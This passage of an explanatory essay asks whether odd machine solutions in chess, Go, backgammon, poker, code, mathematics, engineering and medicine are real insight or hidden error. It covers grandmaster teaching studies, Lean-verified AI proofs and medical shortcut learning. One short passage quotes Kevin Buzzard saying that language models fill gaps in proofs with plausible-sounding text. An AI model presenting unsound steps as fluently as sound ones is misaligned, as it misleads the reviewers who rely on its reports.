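Passing the novelty filter also doesn't prove that a concept is new to grandmasters. The filter can show that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster might know an idea and rarely use it.

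### Teaching four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the study. Each player first chose moves in four positions per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's choice and part of its calculation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

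An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

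All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle, and the first accounts for five of the 11 extra correct answers. If both sets of puzzles were equally hard and all the answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But each player solved several puzzles on each concept, so the answers weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that.

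The bigger problem is that all four players saw AlphaZero's answers, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to this kind of puzzle. They may also have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays, such as to expect a slow move that gains space, rather than the concept itself. Schut and colleagues guarded against this last possibility with their student network by training it on random positions as well. They could have done the same with the grandmasters by showing some of them AlphaZero's answers for unrelated concepts.

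The scoring may also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5, where a pawn can attack it immediately, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero's detour, which seems to waste a move, tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, weakening the shelter of Black's king. In one line of AlphaZero's calculation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White with the better position if the pawn is on h6, but with a lost position otherwise.

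The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculation. Schut and colleagues point out that provoking a pawn move to weaken the king's position is an old idea in human chess. They think the new element may be the quiet queen sacrifice that the provocation makes possible.

One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which puts space ahead of material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. In the second puzzle, the player rejected a pawn advance because Black's rook could then hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero advances the pawn anyway because it rates the rook as badly placed.

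Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mostly in when it applies concepts and how much weight it gives them. Players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules shape what they look for. AlphaZero never learned such rules from people.

If the gains are real, the grandmasters were able to understand concepts that had been unfamiliar to them. AlphaZero may still have had alien competence when it first used those concepts, but a concept stops being alien once a grandmaster can apply it in a new position.

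### Putting the reason into words

Schut and colleagues left the grandmasters to infer each idea from examples. A player could instead ask a language model to explain the move, but the explanation may fit only the positions the model was shown. When Press and Golubev asked Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, for such an explanation, one answer was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This was true of the good positions it had seen and false of the bad ones, but it doesn't explain why the good ones are good.

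Press and Golubev score an explanation by whether its idea carries over to new positions. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and a weaker move loses it. Stockfish played on from both moves to produce three groups of boards:

- good boards, reached after the best move, with the advantage intact
- bad boards, reached after the weaker move
- *nearby* bad boards, reached after the best move and a later mistake that loses the advantage

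The researchers give the language model four good boards and four ordinary bad ones. It must describe a property, called a *motif*, that is present in the good boards and absent from the bad ones, and write it as a short computer program. The researchers then run this program on eight unseen boards from each group. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any group. The motif about the queens was present in all eight nearby bad boards, so it scored zero.

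Their own method, BinProp, has the model build a stock of motifs before it explains any move. The model proposes motifs one at a time, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't overlap too much with those it already has. To explain a move, it picks up to three motifs that fit the boards shown.

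| Model and game | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, chess | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chess | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Fable 5, Go | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Fable 5, draughts | 35.5% | 24.1% |

In chess, Fable 5 had the highest score with BinProp. It also gained the most, partly because it had the lowest score of the eight models when asked directly. DeepSeek had the highest score when asked directly, and BinProp raised it so little that the difference could be chance. In draughts, BinProp made Fable 5's explanations worse but improved those of the other seven models.

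The absolute scores are low. A motif that returned true or false at random would average about 35%, because it would usually get at least a few boards right in every group. Real motifs can score lower by returning the same value on many similar boards, and so getting most of a group wrong at once. A method could therefore raise its score somewhat just by producing more erratic motifs.

Another test suggests that the score does measure something useful about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish's choices more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

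Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp's in 74.6% of responses, but that interval is wider and also includes 50%. Players may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them find a better move, and the study did not test whether they could use the ideas.

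Most of the motifs are familiar, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or pressure on the king. A few are odder, such as one that counts only the material on the central squares from c3 to f6 and another that compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. So some of the difference between an engine's choice and a weaker move can be described in words that chess players already use. This is evidence against the idea that strong machine moves always rest on alien considerations. But the scores are low, so the engine's choices may also depend on considerations that nobody has described.

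BinProp explains which positions tend to win, and Press and Golubev say they don't measure how the engine chose its moves. A good reason for a move can have nothing to do with why the program played it, as when Kasparov's team found a deep reason for Deep Blue's apparently random rook move. A player can still learn from a sound reason the program never used. But BinProp relies on Stockfish to judge which boards are good, so it could produce a convincing explanation for a move that Stockfish overrates. The grandmasters' lessons had the same weakness, since AlphaZero's choice always counted as the right answer.

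### What professionals learned from Go programs

Go professionals have been studying machine moves since 2016, in far greater numbers than any experiment could include. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. (Minkyu Shin, the first author, is not the player Shin Jinseo.)

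They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and scored the human's move by

**100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human's move)**

with both probabilities in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move 55% and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97. The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

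Professionals also departed from known sequences sooner. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not already in their records. This *novel move* had tended to come later as the records grew, but after 2016 it came earlier. Novel moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves before then, and only about 0.09 points lower afterwards. The other moves also improved, by 0.60 points. A game has only one novel move by this definition, so better novel moves can't directly account for much of the overall improvement.

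These figures alone don't show understanding, because a player who memorised the moves KataGo rates highest would score well too. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), contains an extreme example. A 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online match in September 2020 and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves of that match, she lost an average of 1.02 percentage points of win probability per move, compared with 2.35 in her other games. By this measure she had improved a great deal, although the program was supplying the moves.

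### Copying or understanding

In the 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. With these removed, the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
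- The researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's win. Novel moves still came earlier after 2016, so players had not simply taken them from games like these.

They conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation. This seems right for memorising whole games, but much of a Go opening consists of local sequences in the corners. A player can memorise one of these, use it in a new whole-board position, and improve at move 30 without understanding why the sequence works. A memorised move that was KataGo's second choice would also pass the first test, since it is nearly as good as the first choice but doesn't match it.

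Players certainly do memorise, as Shin Jinseo's long opening sequence in his second game against KataGo showed.

Players also seem to have learned more when they could see a program's analysis and not just its games. In the 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals across three periods. Between March 2016 and October 2017, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use it to analyze other positions, and their play barely improved. Then Leela Zero and similar programs became available, which showed a win probability for any move and the predicted continuation. The quality of the professionals' first 50 moves then rose clearly. Players doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve.

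The researchers take this as evidence that people learn from a program's reasoning rather than its moves alone. But win probabilities and continuations aren't reasons in the ordinary sense. The new programs also let players check any position as often as they liked, which helps with memorising as well as understanding. Still, AlphaGo's moves became more useful to study once players could explore what would have happened after a different move.

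Cerioli and colleagues studied the style, not the quality, of professional play between 1980 and 2026. They measured *tension*, which is how much unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo estimate who would own each point, repeatedly added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. Tension is high when one move can affect many groups and areas at once.

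Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than they used to, which brings them closer to strong programs in this respect. They have not adopted two simpler habits of the programs in computer tournaments, which play further from the previous move and closer to the edge. If professionals had only copied the look of machine play, these habits would probably have changed first, so this is some evidence that they absorbed a way of handling the whole board.

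However, tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Part of the change may therefore have had nothing to do with machines. The sharpest increase, though, came in 2016–2019, and they cite other work that found professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled down. They also cite evidence that players converged on fewer patterns, which looks more like copying.

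Professionals therefore seem to have both copied the programs' moves and come to understand some of them. The evidence for copying is strongest in the opening, where the same positions keep coming up. The evidence for understanding is indirect, because none of these studies gave professionals new positions to solve, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. The Go results show that people can learn to play many of the programs' good moves, since professionals now play well in positions where they used to choose worse moves. They don't show that players know why the moves work.

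The improvement reported in the 2020 paper also stops at about move 50. From move 51 to move 140, professionals lost as much win probability as before, although they could study those positions with the same programs. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle games may be too complex, and vary too much from one another, for players to find reusable principles. Six-piece chess endings may be similar, since people have had perfect play to study for decades and still can't explain much of it. In such positions, a move may be good only because thousands of separate lines happen to work out, which would leave no general idea to learn.

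## Strange machine solutions outside Go and chess

Programs also produce strange solutions in fields where there is no win or loss to show whether they were right. How far people can trust such a solution depends on whether they can check it without the program that found it. They can check a short piece of code completely, but with a system that makes medical diagnoses, they may only be able to try it at another hospital and see how much its accuracy drops.

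### A sorting routine that skips a comparison

AlphaDev, a program from Google DeepMind, treats writing low-level computer code as a game. It adds one instruction at a time and earns a reward for code that is correct and fast. In *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mankowitz and colleagues (2023) used it to write routines that sort a few numbers, which computers do constantly.

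AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers contains a shortcut that looks like a mistake. To put the smallest of A, B and C first, a routine should find the minimum of all three, but AlphaDev's takes the minimum of A and B and ignores C. If A is 3, B is 2 and C is 1, this gives 2 instead of 1. The shortcut works because an earlier part of the routine has already put B and C in order, so B is never larger than C and the minimum of A and B is also the minimum of all three. This reduces the routine from 18 instructions to 17. DeepMind's announcement compared the shortcut to AlphaGo's move 37.

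Anyone can check the routine completely, because its behaviour depends only on the order of the three numbers, and there are just 13 possible orders, counting ties. If it sorts all 13 correctly, it always works. The step is correct only because of where it sits in the routine, so a programmer who read only that line could reasonably mistake it for an error.

This check shows that the routine is correct but doesn't show that it is the best possible. Cassio Neri published a better one within weeks, in the note *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

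### Machine proofs, with and without a formal check

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can confirm them by trying each one. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in *Lean*, a programming language whose small, trusted checker verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. As with the solvers for life-and-death problems in Go, it doesn't matter whether a neural network suggested the steps.

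Lean checks only the statement it receives, which may differ from the one people care about. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. A careless translation of "a − b is never negative" can therefore turn a false claim about ordinary subtraction into a trivially true one. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

Checking the translation into Lean takes much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its Astra model, which also formalised each argument in Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, points out that checking the translation means reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The release's records listed the results as reviewed by AI agents,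 and peer review had not yet started.

OpenAI's next release shows how much the formal check matters. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the remaining results might contain errors.

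Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Formalisation catches this kind of error, because Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

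Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's account is right, the withdrawals are evidence that the company checks its own work, but not that outsiders had made much progress in checking it.

Nobody could have reviewed the whole collection of 722 in a day, so the 0.4% error rate implied by three withdrawals is almost meaningless. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

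Formalisation also seems uneven across fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If 42% of manuscripts in every field had one, he would have expected to find 12 or 13 among the 30. Readers therefore have to check whether a particular result has a formal proof rather than rely on the overall percentage.

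Experts may also judge these texts less accurately than human-written ones. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding text, and that they have no reputation to lose. A human author who is unsure of a step often shows it in the writing. If a model writes equally fluently about sound and unsound steps, readers lose that clue.

Checking a proof in Lean no longer has to take years. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Some results may lack a formal proof because Lean's library doesn't yet cover the mathematics they use, so a missing formal proof isn't evidence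 that a result is false. But without one, readers have to trust the model or wait for specialists to check the result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research problems that February, acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Many of these manuscripts answer questions on which experts had no firm opinion, so they are not strange in the way that move 37 was. In mathematics, the closest equivalent to an apparent mistake is a claim that contradicts what experts expect. OpenAI's most famous result of 2026 was such a claim.

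In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most about n raised to a power that gets closer to 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements for which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians were solving other important problems with related techniques, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result. They could hardly have done this without understanding at least part of the model's solution.

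Other results may be correct but mean little to people. Infobae cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who wrote that a colleague could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

### Backgammon plays tested with thousands of dice rolls

Backgammon has a good statistical check for most positions, though not an exact one. Each player rolls dice and moves 15 pieces, called checkers, around a track of 24 points. A checker alone on a point is a *blot*, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start.

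*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, two decades before AlphaGo. It used a neural network to estimate the *equity* of each position, the number of points a player can expect to win on average. It rated some of the game's most familiar plays differently than experts did.

For 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called *slotting*. It leaves a lone checker exposed but builds a strong position if the opponent fails to hit it. The program TD-Gammon rated separating the two checkers furthest from home higher. After the magazine *Inside Backgammon* published an analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the new play and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 almost everyone had switched.

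A more surprising disagreement concerns the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which let him make four moves of four points each. He used two to hit a blot and hold the point, and the other two to build a block in front of the opponent's checkers. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon agreed with the first two moves but used the others to bring both rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would normally reject this because it gives up what they considered a better defensive point and a better blocking point.

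Players settle such disagreements with a *rollout*:

1. Set up the position after each of the two plays.
2. Have a program play both sides to the end of the game, with random dice.
3. Repeat this several thousand times for each play and compare the average results.

In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play averaged nearly a tenth of a point per game more than the alternative. To check whether luck could explain this lead, suppose a single game's result has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. After 5,000 games with each play, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.026 points, so a lead of 0.1 is nearly four standard errors. Two plays often differ by only 0.01 points, and a lead that small would take about 135,000 games with each play to reach two standard errors.

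Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the 4-4 result, but playing more games can't remove the program's own errors. The same program chose the play and played out the games, so it might have handled the positions after Sylvester's choice badly. Tesauro reports that this rarely matters in practice. Even rollouts by a program of intermediate strength had proved reliable for most ordinary positions, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. A rollout also plays on to a real result, so it tests the network's estimate more severely than repeating the estimate would.

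The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, a large error compared with the differences between plays. It still chose well because the positions it compared were very similar. If it overrated two positions by the same 0.15 points, it still ranked them correctly. It could therefore choose a good play even when its estimate of who was winning was poor.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and judged that it evaluated unclear positions far better than he did. But he thought people could often find a better play in technical positions where they could calculate the answer. His objection to a play therefore deserved much more weight in a technical position than in an unclear one.

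Tesauro also saw why learning from self-play might fail in games without dice. Dice lead to varied positions, but a program learning checkers or Go without them might explore only a narrow range of positions and learn "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Other researchers had already observed such failures in both games. KataGo's trouble with rings, nearly 30 years later, looks like a milder version of the same problem.

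### Why one poker bet cannot be judged alone

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a player who always plays the same hand the same way gives information away. Good strategies therefore include some randomness, which changes what counts as a mistake.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot on the last round. A player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and can bet 100 chips. The opponent, who can beat only the worthless hands, must call the bet or fold. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling gives the opponent an average of

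**1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0**

so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half. Its average is also zero, the same as giving up the hand without betting.

So a spectator who watches the player bluff, lose 100 chips and show a worthless hand has not seen a mistake, because bluffing and giving up are equally good against this opponent. The player's mistake, if there is one, is in how often they bluff. If half the bets were bluffs, an opponent who called every time would gain an average of 50 chips per call. An observer would need to see many hands, or the strategy itself, to detect that.

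More generally, when two strategies are in equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing theirs, every action a player sometimes chooses in a situation has the same average value there. Only an action that no sound strategy would use there, such as folding an unbeatable hand on the last round, is always a mistake.

This makes it hard to assess the strange bets of poker programs one by one. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which played six-player no-limit hold'em against professionals. Pluribus often made a *donk bet*, in which a player who only called in one betting round bets first in the next. The name comes from "donkey", slang for a bad player, and players traditionally consider the bet a mistake.

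Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 0.048 of a *big blind* (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. That average is less than two standard errors above zero, even though the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. The record is decent evidence that Pluribus is stronger than its opponents, but much weaker evidence that its donk bets were sound.

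Two-player *limit* hold'em, a simpler form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet, allows a stricter test because researchers can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against a program. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling et al., 2015) reports that a perfect opponent would win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the program Cepheus, too little for a person to detect in a lifetime of play. Cepheus plays more weak hands than most people do and re-raises more readily with low pairs. Even if these habits are errors, Cepheus can lose no more than that thousandth of a big blind per hand from all its errors combined.

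No-limit poker is too large for the full calculation, but researchers can look for a strategy that beats a given program. Lisý and Bowling (2017) did this with several programs designed to approximate an equilibrium and found that a fairly simple opponent could beat them by large margins. As with KataGo, the programs had done well against ordinary opponents, and their weaknesses appeared only when someone looked for them.

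### Designs that engineers can build and measure

Engineers can't prove that a strange device works in all conditions, but they can build it and measure its performance. At the end of 2024, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton published a method for designing radio chips. A neural network predicts how a pattern of tiny metal squares will affect a high-frequency signal, which takes much less time than a full simulation. A search program then changes the pattern until the prediction meets the specification.

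Human designers build such circuits from standard shapes whose purposes they know. The program's patterns look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. His group had chips made from some of the designs, and measurements confirmed that they worked. He has also said that the method produces faulty designs that human engineers must correct. Engineers therefore can't tell from an odd layout whether a design works, and have to measure it.

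A successful test shows only that a design works under the conditions tested. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a chip to distinguish two tones. The resulting circuit worked, although some of its cells had no visible connection to the output. When he disabled some of these cells, the circuit performed worse, apparently because they influenced their neighbours through the physics of that particular chip. The circuit also performed less well in another region of the same chip. An engineer who had called the design unsound would have underestimated how well it did in the test, but would have been right to doubt that it would work as well elsewhere.

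A design program from Mario Krenn's group proposed a physics experiment that seemed to leave out an essential step. The experiment was meant to entangle two particles that have never met, so that measurements on them are correlated in ways that classical physics can't explain. The standard method starts with two entangled pairs and jointly measures one particle from each. The program's layout uses neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement, and relies instead on making it impossible to tell which source a photon came from. A team at Nanjing University led by Xiao-Song Ma built the experiment and reported in December 2024 that it produced the entanglement. As with AlphaDev's routine, the missing step was unnecessary in that arrangement.

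Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) applied a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, publishing 50 designs that outperform the best human plans in simulation. Adhikari, who has worked on the LIGO detectors for many years, has described the program's early layouts as almost impossible to read. One included an extra ring, kilometres long, that seemed to have no purpose. After months of study, his group concluded that the ring reduced quantum noise through a principle Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier.

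That explanation makes the ring more credible, but nobody has built these detectors. A simulation is a weaker test than an experiment because the search favors whatever scores well in the simulator, even if the score comes from an error in the simulator. That risk is probably modest here because physicists understand light and mirrors well, but it would be much greater in a field with poorer models.

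### Medical images and the mark of the hospital

In medicine, a high score may be misleading. In the standard early example, Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems (*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, 2018). About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

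The researchers scored the network by how often it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 93% on new images from the same two hospital systems but only 82% at a third. A network could also identify which hospital system an image came from almost without error. Because pneumonia was much more common at one of the two, ranking images by hospital system alone would score 86%.

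When the researchers mapped which parts of an X-ray influenced the network, some of the influence came from the corners, where technicians place a metal marker. A radiologist would have been right to object that pneumonia does not appear there. The network's record seemed to count against that objection, but it came from hospitals where the marker helped predict pneumonia.

Larger and newer models still have this problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models that turn tissue images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, through differences in staining and similar details. Biological features outweighed centre-specific ones in only one model, and only slightly. When a classifier based on these models got a cancer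 type wrong, it tended to confuse the image with others from the same centre.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily such patterns can be mistaken for a discovery. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, they trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 63% for beans and 73% for beer on the same scale as above. Knee anatomy doesn't plausibly reveal either habit, so the networks presumably picked up clues to the clinic, the equipment or the patient's background. If the researchers had chosen a medically plausible question, the same scores might have looked like a new finding.

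Testing at another hospital helps, but it is a much weaker check than Lean or a rollout. The second hospital's images may contain the same shortcut, which would let a bad model pass. A sound model may also score lower there because the patients differ. The answers used for scoring usually come from doctors, so a model that detects something they miss will seem to make a mistake.

A pattern in medical scans that experts can't see may be more than a mark left by one hospital. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, including scans from hospitals outside the training data. Radiologists can't do this, and the researchers ruled out several obvious explanations, such as body size and disease. The networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that people could barely recognise them as X-rays.

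### Whether such patterns are knowledge

The philosophical dispute is about patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people. It grew out of *adversarial examples*, images changed so slightly that people see no difference, but a network classifies them wrongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often alter patterns that really help to identify the object, whereas many researchers had assumed that the changes exploit errors in the network.

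"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if the correlation remains after an adversary makes the most harmful small change to each image. In symbols, if y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the feature's value for image x, the feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful when the average stays above zero after those changes. The paper calls features that are useful but not robustly useful *non-robust*.

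Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn about real objects from such features alone:

1. Take a set of small photographs of ten types of object, and pick a new class at random for each one.
2. Change each photograph imperceptibly until an existing network assigns it to the new class.
3. Relabel it with the new class, so that a photograph of a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on these photographs and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

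To a person, the training set is nonsense because the labels have nothing to do with what the photographs show. But the new network classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a normally trained network. It could only have learned to do this from the imperceptible changes, so they must contain information about real cats and dogs.

The result does not cover every adversarial example. In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran presented changes that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about the objects. So some adversarial examples are plain errors, while others exploit useful patterns.

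In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked what it means for science if a network finds a pattern that predicts well but that no human can interpret. The pattern may be something real that people's senses and concepts miss, or it may be an *artefact*, produced by how the data or the network works rather than by the thing under study. Accuracy alone doesn't separate these cases, because an artefact can also predict well.

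Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact that shows roughly where the sun is. Someone who knows how lenses cause it can use it safely, but someone who doesn't may mistake it for an object in the scene. Buckner similarly warns against both discarding uninterpretable patterns and using them naively. He wants a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce, so that people can recognise them and know when they are reliable.

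On this view, the hospital marker in Zech's X-rays carries real information about which hospital the patient went to, not about the patient's lungs, and it stops being useful when the mix of hospitals changes. The evidence from Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle whether their patterns have the same limitation. They tested the new network on photographs from the same collection, so a pattern created by how people gathered or compressed those photographs could have passed the test.

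Whether a pattern counts as knowledge should therefore depend on whether its predictions hold when the suspected cause of an artefact changes. If they still hold with new cameras, different hospitals and other ways of preparing the data, the pattern is harder to dismiss as a mere artefact, though it may still be opaque. Buckner's distinction adds to the choice between alien competence and hidden error, because a program can predict correctly for years while detecting something other than what its users think it detects.

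### The claim that "move 37" moments are now common

The Wall Street Journal published an article about move 37 for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site, the article appeared on 7 August 2026, and its main claim was that the kind of inhuman creativity that was exceptional ten years ago has become common across AI. In March, Hassabis had already credited AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and tests algorithms, with its own "Move 37 moment".

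According to El Balad's summary, the Journal gives examples of unexpected solutions from medicine, engineering and programming, but the summary names no system, result or independent test for any of them. It is also unreliable about the original move. It says AlphaGo placed a stone "at position 37", although 37 was the number of the move, and that Lee Sedol considered the move illogical, which conflicts with what he told reporters after the game. The summary therefore gives no reason to believe that the solutions were good or common.

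Testing the claim requires a definition of a "move 37" moment. If it means a solution that experts first take for a mistake and later find to be good, a solution that is merely new or impressive doesn't qualify. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. Anyone can verify it by expanding the algebra, but it doesn't meet this definition because no expert had first taken it for a mistake.

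AlphaDev's routine is a good example from programming, though it dates from 2023. In engineering and physics, the Nanjing experiment is equally good, and the Princeton chips come close because measurements confirmed designs that engineers could not explain. The strange gravitational-wave detectors have been tested successfully only in simulations. Medicine supports the claim least, because the odd patterns researchers traced there were often shortcuts.

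In 2026, the strongest evidence that strange machine solutions can be right comes from mathematics, where Lean can confirm results that no human has fully read. But nobody can yet say how common these successes are. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant. The 372 families of results would be about 9% of that number, and some of them have no formal proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would show how often the model succeeds, but mathematicians would also need to see the strange ideas that failed to learn how often its strange ideas are good.
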